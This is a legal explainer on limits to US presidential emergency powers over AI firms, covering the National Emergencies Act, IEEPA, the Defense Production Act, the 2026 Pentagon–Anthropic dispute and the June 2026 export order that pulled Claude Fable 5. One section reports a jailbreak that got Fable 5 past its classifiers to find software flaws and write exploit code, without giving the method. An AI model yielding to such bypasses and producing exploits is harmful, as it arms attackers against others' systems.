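# Limits on presidential emergency power over artificial intelligence in the United States

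## How emergency power works in American law

Emergency powers legally allow a government to act faster or go further in a crisis than it may in ordinary times. In the United States, Congress has delegated nearly all of them to the president or an agency by statute. Several apply to the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) and to the chips, data centers and electricity those companies depend on. The best-known group becomes available only after the president declares a national emergency.

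On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress." The speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare an emergency, that no vote followed, and that Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had made no progress since September.

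The National Emergencies Act of 1976 authorizes only the president to declare a national emergency in order to use special powers written into other statutes. A senator holds none of those powers, so a senator's declaration would not activate them. Congress can pass a law about AI at any time without declaring an emergency, as long as the president signs the bill or two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto.

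### The Constitution and the steel seizure case

Unlike many national constitutions, the US Constitution has no chapter on states of emergency that lets the head of state suspend some rights. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), Elizabeth Goitein observes that the Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Goitein works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that favors tighter limits on such powers. The few clauses that mention a crisis are mostly in Article I, which concerns Congress. One allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review a detention, only during a rebellion or invasion. Another lets Congress provide for calling out the militia to repel invasions.

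Presidents have nonetheless claimed an inherent power to act in emergencies, and the Supreme Court's main ruling on that claim is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on no particular statute, and government lawyers argued that his general powers as chief executive and commander in chief were enough. The companies sued, and within two months the Court ruled against Truman, 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

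Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's separate one, which sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done. A president's power is greatest when he acts with congressional authorization, because he has his own authority plus whatever Congress can delegate. President Jimmy Carter had that authorization by statute when he froze Iranian government assets in November 1979, after militants took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court relied on the same statute to uphold later orders that moved the frozen assets.

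Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, Jackson wrote of a "zone of twilight" in which the result is likely to depend on events. *Dames & Moore* is the usual example here too. The agreement that freed the hostages obliged President Ronald Reagan to suspend private claims against Iran in American courts. The justices found no statute that directly authorized the suspension, but they upheld it, largely because Congress had gone along with similar settlements for decades.

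A president who defies the expressed or implied will of Congress has power at its "lowest ebb", and can prevail only if the Constitution gives the matter to the president alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had set other procedures for taking over private plants and Truman had not followed them. Presidents rarely win from this position, but in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Court let the president disregard a law about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, reasoning that recognizing foreign governments is the president's decision.

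Whether an AI company must obey a presidential order depends largely on whether a statute authorizes it. Truman's lawyers had no statute that fit his 1952 seizure of the steel mills, but a president today has many more to choose from.

### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

Congress passed the Act to end old emergencies and limit new ones. According to Becky Little of History.com, a Senate special committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect: Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, Truman's from the Korean War, and two that Richard Nixon had declared. The Act ended all four and set up a procedure for future emergencies.

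The president declares an emergency by proclamation or executive order. The president sends the declaration to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to Harvard Law School's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). Congress does not have to approve the declaration first, and the president does not have to submit evidence.

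The president must also name the statute that contains an emergency power before using it. In 2019, for instance, President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border and named section 2808 of Title 10, which allows military construction that Congress has not otherwise authorized. Presidents had activated that section three times by March 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2020). A president can name more statutes later, and some emergencies expand this way. Trump declared the current energy emergency in January 2025, expanded it that March and again in February 2026, and issued five more determinations under it in April 2026.

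The naming rule also means that declaring an emergency gives the president no general authority. In August 2025 Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C., after a 30-day statutory limit expired. Goitein replied that none of the powers available under a declaration covers that police force.

An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before that date, publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. Renewal is now almost automatic. The oldest emergency in force is one Carter declared in November 1979. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, the 25th annual renewal in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Trump also declared a trade emergency in April 2025 to impose tariffs. The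 Supreme Court struck down those tariffs in February 2026, but the next month Trump told Congress that the emergency would continue past April 2, in a message reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). An emergency can evidently outlast its original purpose and remain available for other uses.

Each chamber of Congress must meet within six months of a declaration, and again in every six-month period while the emergency lasts, to consider a vote on ending it. Congress has mostly skipped these meetings, and the Act sets no consequence for doing so. The president must report every six months on what the government has spent because of the emergency.

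An emergency ends if it lapses, if the president issues a proclamation ending it, or if Congress ends it by joint resolution, which must pass both chambers and which the president can veto like any bill. The Act provides for a fast-track vote on such a resolution, with deadlines meant to keep a committee from holding it indefinitely.

### How *Chadha* changed the ending

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally gave Congress a stronger check, letting the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. This is called a legislative veto, and Congress had put versions of it into many statutes as a condition of delegating power.

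The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers of Congress overturn executive actions without presenting the decision to the president, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa, but the House of Representatives alone had voted to reverse that decision, as the immigration statute allowed. The Court held that Congress is legislating when it changes someone's legal rights, and that legislation must pass both chambers and go to the president. The National Emergencies Act had allowed Congress to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but does not go to the president. Congress therefore amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which does.

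The amendment fixed the constitutional defect and gave the president a say in whether his own emergency should end. When both chambers voted in 2019 to overturn the border emergency, Trump vetoed the resolution. Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override him, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but President Joe Biden signed that one. It is the only termination by joint resolution in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which covers every declaration since the Act took effect.

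### No definition of "emergency"

The National Emergencies Act does not define "emergency." One argument for leaving the term undefined is that Congress cannot list in advance crises that nobody expects. Goitein, a critic of broad executive power, also accepts that a large deliberative body will sometimes move too slowly. But without a definition, the decision rests almost entirely with the president. Judges often treat a direct challenge to a declaration as a political question, which is left to the elected branches, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026).

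For four decades presidents mostly restrained themselves outside foreign sanctions. Goitein counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not involve sanctions, all responses to sudden events. That year Trump used the border emergency to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund, saying, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." In 2022 Biden tried to forgive student debt under a statute tied to the COVID-19 emergency, but the Supreme Court blocked the plan. In his second term Trump declared nine emergencies in eight months, compared with eleven in Biden's four years. Jackson had warned in the steel case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

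A president could declare an emergency over AI without meeting any legal test of whether one exists. The limits on his power would come from the statutes he named.

### How many emergencies, and how many powers

The Brennan Center lists 91 emergency declarations up to June 24, 2026. It shows that 47 of those emergencies had been declared or renewed within the previous year, which is the best available figure for emergencies in force. The Preamble puts the number at 48. An exact count is hard because presidents have not always followed the formal procedures for ending or renewing emergencies. Nobody did either for the 2009 emergency over H1N1 influenza, for example, though under the Act it should have lapsed after a year. One of the emergencies concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a gap between notices, but the government still treats it as continuous.

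Brennan Center researchers spent two years searching federal statutes for powers that a national emergency declaration makes available. Goitein put the total at 137 in 2025, one more than the Brennan Center (2019) listed. The powers cover subjects including agriculture, troop deployments and the control of communications facilities. According to Diamond, nearly 100 have no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself. Some counts are higher, such as the roughly 150 emergency provisions mentioned in the Yale Journal on Regulation, because some statutes depend on other triggers. Major disasters and public health emergencies each have a separate legal framework.

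### What IEEPA allows

The emergency power that presidents use most is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, which lets the president regulate or block foreign-linked transactions during a declared national emergency. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that arises wholly or substantially outside the United States. The president can then investigate, freeze or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, which can affect American companies and their assets too. IEEPA lets the president confiscate property, rather than freeze it, only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the country, and only if the property belongs to a foreign enemy, so it gives no authority to confiscate an American AI developer. Congress also exempted ordinary personal communications, most humanitarian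 donations, travel, and "informational materials" such as publications and films, except for some material that export controls already cover. In 2020 two federal courts relied on these exemptions when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. It is unclear how the exemption for informational materials would apply to model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model.

A president might not need to declare a new emergency to use IEEPA on AI. Trump declared one in 2019 over foreign-made communications technology, and Biden declared one in 2023 over American investment in sensitive technologies abroad, including AI. Both were still in force in mid-2026, as was a 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI amended the 2015 emergency, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

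### Three kinds of power over AI

IEEPA is one of several statutes that allow the federal government to command, restrict or exclude an AI company. Most of the others do not require a declared national emergency. The table sorts the main statutes by what the government must do before using them.

| What must come first | Power | What it lets the government do | Effect of ending every national emergency |
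|---|---|---|---|
| A declared national emergency | IEEPA | Block or regulate foreign-linked transactions | Generally unavailable |
| Some other finding: the needs of national defense | Defense Production Act, Title I | Issue priority orders to companies | None |
| Some other finding: a shortage or similar strain on the grid | Electricity orders under the Federal Power Act | Direct power plants and grid connections for a limited time | None |
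| No emergency | Export licensing under the Export Control Reform Act | Require a license before technology goes abroad or to a foreign national | None |
| No emergency | Supply-chain exclusion under procurement statutes | Bar a supplier from some or all federal work | None |

A priority order makes a company accept a government contract and perform it ahead of others. The president has to find that the contract serves the national defense, which he can do in peacetime. An electricity order depends on an emergency in the everyday sense, but the energy secretary rather than the president identifies it, and the National Emergencies Act does not apply.

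Export licensing is a standing system. The Commerce Department can extend it to a single company without public rulemaking by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a license. A supply-chain risk designation requires a finding that a supplier threatens the security of government systems. The government can make that finding even when there is no emergency.

A reform of the National Emergencies Act, such as a rule that emergencies expire unless Congress approves them, would therefore constrain IEEPA but not the other four powers in the table. It would do little for an AI company worried about a priority order or a sudden license requirement.

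Some statutes depend only partly on a national emergency. Diamond notes that a waiver in a different part of the Defense Production Act, concerning government investment in domestic industry, does require a declared national emergency. Trump used the energy emergency to invoke that waiver. Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president power over communications facilities in any of several situations, including a threat of war, a public disaster or a national emergency.

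Congress can also move a power from one row to another, as it did with export controls. The older statute that authorized them repeatedly expired, and presidents kept the rules in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA. Six of the 91 declarations on the Brennan Center's list are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", the earliest from 1983. In 2018 Congress gave most of the system a permanent statute, and export licensing stopped depending on an emergency. Even so, in the summer of 2025 Trump renewed the last of the six, which dates from August 2001.

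## Orders to AI companies under the Defense Production Act

Unlike most of the powers in the table above, which let the government restrict what companies do, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets it compel them to do something. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to obtain an AI model on terms its developer had refused.

Congress passed the Act early in the Korean War to steer private industry toward military needs. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, the original Act had seven titles, and Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including one that allowed the government to requisition property and another that allowed it to set prices and wages. Only Titles I, III and VII remain, so the Act no longer gives the government an outright power to seize an AI company's data centers or model weights.

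### What each title allows

The Act's power to compel companies comes from Title I, which lets the president, or an agency acting for him, issue priority orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. Allocation means deciding who receives them and on what conditions. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government regularly uses the Act to put its defense orders first, including orders for software. It used allocation in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, but has barely used it since. Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

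To issue a priority order, the president need only deem it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act sets a stricter test for using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without causing real hardship in that market.

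Under Title III, the government can make or guarantee loans, promise to buy a product, or pay subsidies so that domestic industry produces more of something the military needs. Before making purchases or paying subsidies, the president must determine that the item is essential to national defense, that industry would not supply it in time without help, and that the chosen form of support is the most practical and cost-effective one. Spending more than $50 million on a single shortfall also requires an act of Congress. The president can waive these conditions either during a declared national emergency or by finding that a shortfall would severely impair national defense, so a waiver does not require an emergency.

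Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, and the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The government can also use this money to gain influence over companies. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock under Title III, a deal that positioned the department to become its largest shareholder. Title III does not explicitly mention buying shares, but if it allows such purchases, the government could also buy a stake in an AI developer that agreed to sell. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes both parties for using the Act to subsidize industries they favor.

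Title VII contains the definitions and several powers. One lets the president demand information from any person when he considers it necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act. The agency requesting the information must first define the purpose of its inquiry and make sure no other agency already has adequate data. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the government must keep most of what it collects confidential.

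Title VII also lets the president bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement on a joint plan if he finds conditions that may directly threaten national defense or preparedness. No company has to join, but those that follow an approved plan gain a defense against antitrust suits. AI developers could use such an agreement to coordinate their response to the theft of model weights, for example.

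All of these powers depend on the Act's definition of "national defense," which is broad. The term covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and aid to foreign countries for their militaries or critical infrastructure, along with directly related activities. Congress added disaster preparedness in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. An AI model that the armed forces already use fits the definition easily, but one sold only to consumers would be harder to fit unless the government could connect it to infrastructure or homeland security.

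### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden was the first to use the Act to regulate AI developers. His executive order of October 2023 relied on Title VII's power to gather information to require reports from companies building the most powerful models. The companies had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

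Republicans called this overreach. The wording of Title VII gives their case some support, because the information the government collects must help it enforce or administer the Act. A survey of how many advanced chips American factories can make plainly meets that requirement, since the government might later issue priority orders for chips. Safety test results are further from the Act's original purpose of securing supplies, and a continuing duty to report them looks more like ordinary regulation, which Congress had not enacted for AI.

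The Biden administration argued that the country needed a reliable supply of safe AI for its defense and critical infrastructure. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting that infrastructure, and Title VII lets the president decide whether information is needed. On the text alone, the administration probably had the better argument, at least for models that the government might buy or that infrastructure operators might depend on. Its argument was weaker for a company with no such customers.

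The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, but Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that the precedent makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. However, requiring a company to hand over information burdens it much less than requiring it to supply a product.

### The threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it did not.

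The disagreement was over two restrictions in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally agreed to both, but in January Hegseth told the department to put standard language allowing "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not give up the restrictions.

Hegseth did not say what an order would require. Rozenshtein concluded that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, and that Title I's reach depends on what the government demands. The Pentagon could demand to be served first, to get Claude without the contractual restrictions, or to have Anthropic retrain the model.

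#### Priority access to the existing product

Title I clearly supports an order to serve the Pentagon first. Anthropic's computers process customers' requests to Claude, and if capacity ran short, a priority order could put military requests ahead of everyone else's. The Pentagon would get faster service, but with the same model and usage policy. Nobody in the February dispute contested this power, but it would not have given Hegseth what he wanted.

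#### The same model without usage restrictions

The statute is ambiguous about whether Claude becomes a different product when the contract allows different uses. The government would argue that it does not, because the model's weights and abilities stay the same, and that it is only asking for different terms of sale. Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate, and a condition letting the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose seems to fit those words.

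Anthropic would reply that its usage policy is part of the service it sells. It does not offer unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the Pentagon would be ordering a new product. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support this argument, because a company may normally reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can override both protections, and the commerce secretary answers to the president.

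Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought that neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed but thought the Act's broad allocation language somewhat favored the government. That seems right as a reading of the text, though little past practice supports it. Past allocations mostly decided who got scarce goods such as copper, and they did not settle whether a buyer could use a product in a way its maker had objected to.

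#### A retrained model

Dropping the contractual restrictions might not have been enough for the Pentagon, because a model's training can cause it to refuse tasks that the contract permits. The government might therefore order Anthropic to train a version of Claude that does not refuse those tasks.

The Defense Production Act most likely does not authorize the government to order a company to retrain a model. A retrained model looks much more like a new product than like the existing model under a new contract, and Title I does not clearly say that the government can make a company create something it does not sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, has argued that if Congress had wanted to require this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authorization from Congress for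 powers of vast economic or political significance, would strengthen that argument.

There is a serious contrary argument that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, so the government could describe retraining as a service it is entitled to order. Baker himself notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have both taken the view that a company can be forced to accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make. A court that accepted this view would have much less reason to distinguish retraining from any other contract.

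The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would be in a stronger position against Anthropic because the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. But the judge's objection to filling gaps in a statute would still apply to an order for a product that Title I does not mention.

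An order to retrain a model might also violate the First Amendment if the developer's choices about how the model responds are a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some choices about what an algorithm shows people as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. It is still unclear whether the protection covers training an AI model.

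#### Pressure without an order

A company that received an unlawful order would still be in a difficult position, because disobedience is a crime. Bullock therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can arrive within days. Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's mind. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work.

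The threat was also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's description of Anthropic as a risk to the military's supply chain, because an order under Title I would have implied that national defense needed Claude. The Pentagon then acted on the supply-chain complaint and blacklisted Anthropic.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

A bipartisan group in the House introduced H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, to revise the Defense Production Act and extend it for five years. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on April 15, 2026. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

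The bill's most important change for AI companies is a new condition on Title I. The president could use the powers only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster he has declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The Congressional Research Service says this condition may apply to all of Title I. If it does, priority orders would require an emergency or disaster first, and a later law making national emergencies harder to prolong would affect them too.

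The wording may not achieve this. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds the condition to the subsection on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, not to the subsection that authorizes priority orders and allocation. A demand that one company supply one model to the Pentagon is hard to describe as control of general distribution. Read literally, the bill would still let the president issue that order without an emergency, so Congress would need to move the condition to cover such cases.

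The introduced bill changes the subsection on priority orders only by deleting "or appropriate", so that the president would have to consider an order necessary. This is a higher standard on paper, but the president would still apply it. The bill also limits control of general distribution to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress that it is essential.

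Another provision would let agencies waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under Title I. A company's right to reject an order for something it does not supply comes from a regulation, so if AI counted as a critical technology, an agency might try to use the provision to set that right aside.

#### Moving decisions away from the president

The bill would also transfer some of the president's decisions to other officials. The executive director of the Defense Production Act Committee, an existing group of senior officials, would coordinate the use of Title I. The treasury secretary would manage the Act's fund in place of the defense secretary. After consulting the executive director, a committee member would make the findings that the president now makes for purchases and subsidies under Title III.

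These changes would spread responsibility across the executive branch and require more people to agree before money went out. They would do less to make decisions independent of the president. He appoints the head of the White House budget office, who would be the executive director, and can dismiss both that official and the treasury secretary. A president determined to pressure a company could probably get the decisions he wanted.

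Some of the bill's financial rules would be stricter. It would remove Title III's waiver for emergencies and shortfalls. It would also bar the government from buying shares in a company under the Act, including an AI developer, if that would leave it holding 15 percent or more. But the bill would loosen the rule that Congress must pass a law before the government spends above a set threshold on a shortfall. The threshold would rise to $100 million, and spending above it would require only a notice.

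#### Whether it would have stopped the February threat

If the bill had been in force on February 24, and courts had applied its emergency condition to orders aimed at one company, Hegseth could not have relied on the ordinary needs of the military alone. But Trump could have declared a national emergency over military AI that same day.

The president might not have needed to declare a new emergency, since dozens were already in force. The bill requires the president to use the powers "to address" the emergency, so the government would have had to connect its demand for Claude to one of them. The emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001 would have been an obvious choice, because the Pentagon could present surveillance as counterterrorism. A judge might reject a far-fetched connection, but this is a weak limit because judges generally defer to presidents on national security.

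Under the condition, the procedures of the National Emergencies Act would also have applied, but Congress could hardly have voted to end a new emergency by Friday. Those procedures begin only with a formal declaration, and Hegseth pressured Anthropic without issuing any order.

The bill would probably not have stopped the threat, because it changes when the president can act under Title I, and the dispute with Anthropic was about what he can demand. Congress could limit those demands by stating that Title I does not require a company to supply a product it does not sell or to change how it trains a model. It could also decide whether a supplier's usage restrictions still apply under a priority order. Rozenshtein would go further and have Congress write rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, rather than leave the Pentagon and companies to settle them by contract. The risk of any such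 limit is that the government might need a modified model quickly, for instance to defend against a cyberattack, and the developer might refuse to help.

### The Act's expiry date

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which regularly gives Congress a chance to change it. Congress has usually only extended the expiration date. It has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for several years and sometimes for a few months.

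The last two extensions of the Defense Production Act were short. In December 2025, the annual defense authorization law moved the Act's expiry from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress extended it again in a stopgap funding bill, H.R. 6500, which the Senate passed 90–6 in August and the House passed 370–48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2026) changes the expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and changes nothing else in the Act. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

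In June, Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama proposed adding a longer extension to the House's defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have kept the Act in force until September 30, 2031, the same date as in H.R. 7688, but without any of that bill's new limits.

On December 8, 2026, the Defense Production Act was still due to expire on December 11. Two bills that could carry another extension were before the House, but neither had become law. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated December 8, is the defense authorization bill. The *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would fund the government until March 19, 2027.

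If Congress does not extend the Act by that date, the government will lose the authority to issue new priority orders under Title I, provide finance under Title III and demand information under Title VII. The provisions on voluntary agreements will continue because they have no expiry date. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, and Congress restored it both times.

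## Orders to withdraw an AI model under export control law

The government can use the Defense Production Act to make a company supply something, and export control law to stop it from doing so. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models worldwide. The president did not have to declare an emergency, and no court decided whether the order was lawful.

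### The launch and the reported bypass

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. In April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave the first Mythos model only to selected organizations so that they could fix their own software before hackers had similar tools.

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied and went on general release. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with hacking.

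Some officials already distrusted Anthropic's control over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

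Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies.

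### Two accounts of June 12

The administration says it used export controls only after persuasion failed. Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. Officials also reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said the White House did not mention this when they discussed the jailbreak.

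People close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. By their account, officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It added that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

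Both sides agree that the jailbreak existed and that Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials first asked. They disagree about how much warning the company had and how dangerous the jailbreak was. The public evidence on the danger favors Anthropic. Its later tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

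These tests covered only the technique in Amazon's report, so they could not rule out a worse jailbreak. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find one that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. An official who gave more weight to that possibility could reasonably have wanted the model withdrawn while experts investigated.

### The order and its end

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a license before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That term excludes lawful permanent residents, so the order affected Anthropic engineers on work visas but not green-card holders. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

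By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for all users, including American customers. The British government's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list and to its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked. That same day, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request and without a public order.

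Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and access returned on July 1. His letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic described its promises in more detail, saying it would give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, quickly report serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

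Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Four weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic's commitments were formally voluntary, but the company made them while the government was blocking its best product.

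### The legal authority Lutnick cited

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department permanent authority over exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item.

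The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports by publishing a rule that applies to everyone, but an is-informed letter binds one company and takes effect immediately. BIS has regularly used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). BIS used the same procedure in its letter to Anthropic, but the restriction covered almost everyone in the world who was not American.

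Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding some factual basis, but the firm found no precedent for using the provision to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

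The government could argue that a narrower order would have been useless. Anthropic already blocked access from China, and an intelligence officer could get around the block by opening an account in another country. This is a fair reason to cover more countries than the regulation lists, but it does not explain why the order had to include Anthropic's own employees, whose identities the company knew.

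The other provision is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used it, according to an export control expert cited in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The next paragraph of the statute sets out a process for identifying such technologies, which includes consultation among agencies and public notice. If a court held that this process must come first, the provision would not support Lutnick's order. The government would presumably reply that an interim control is pointless if it has to wait for public comments.

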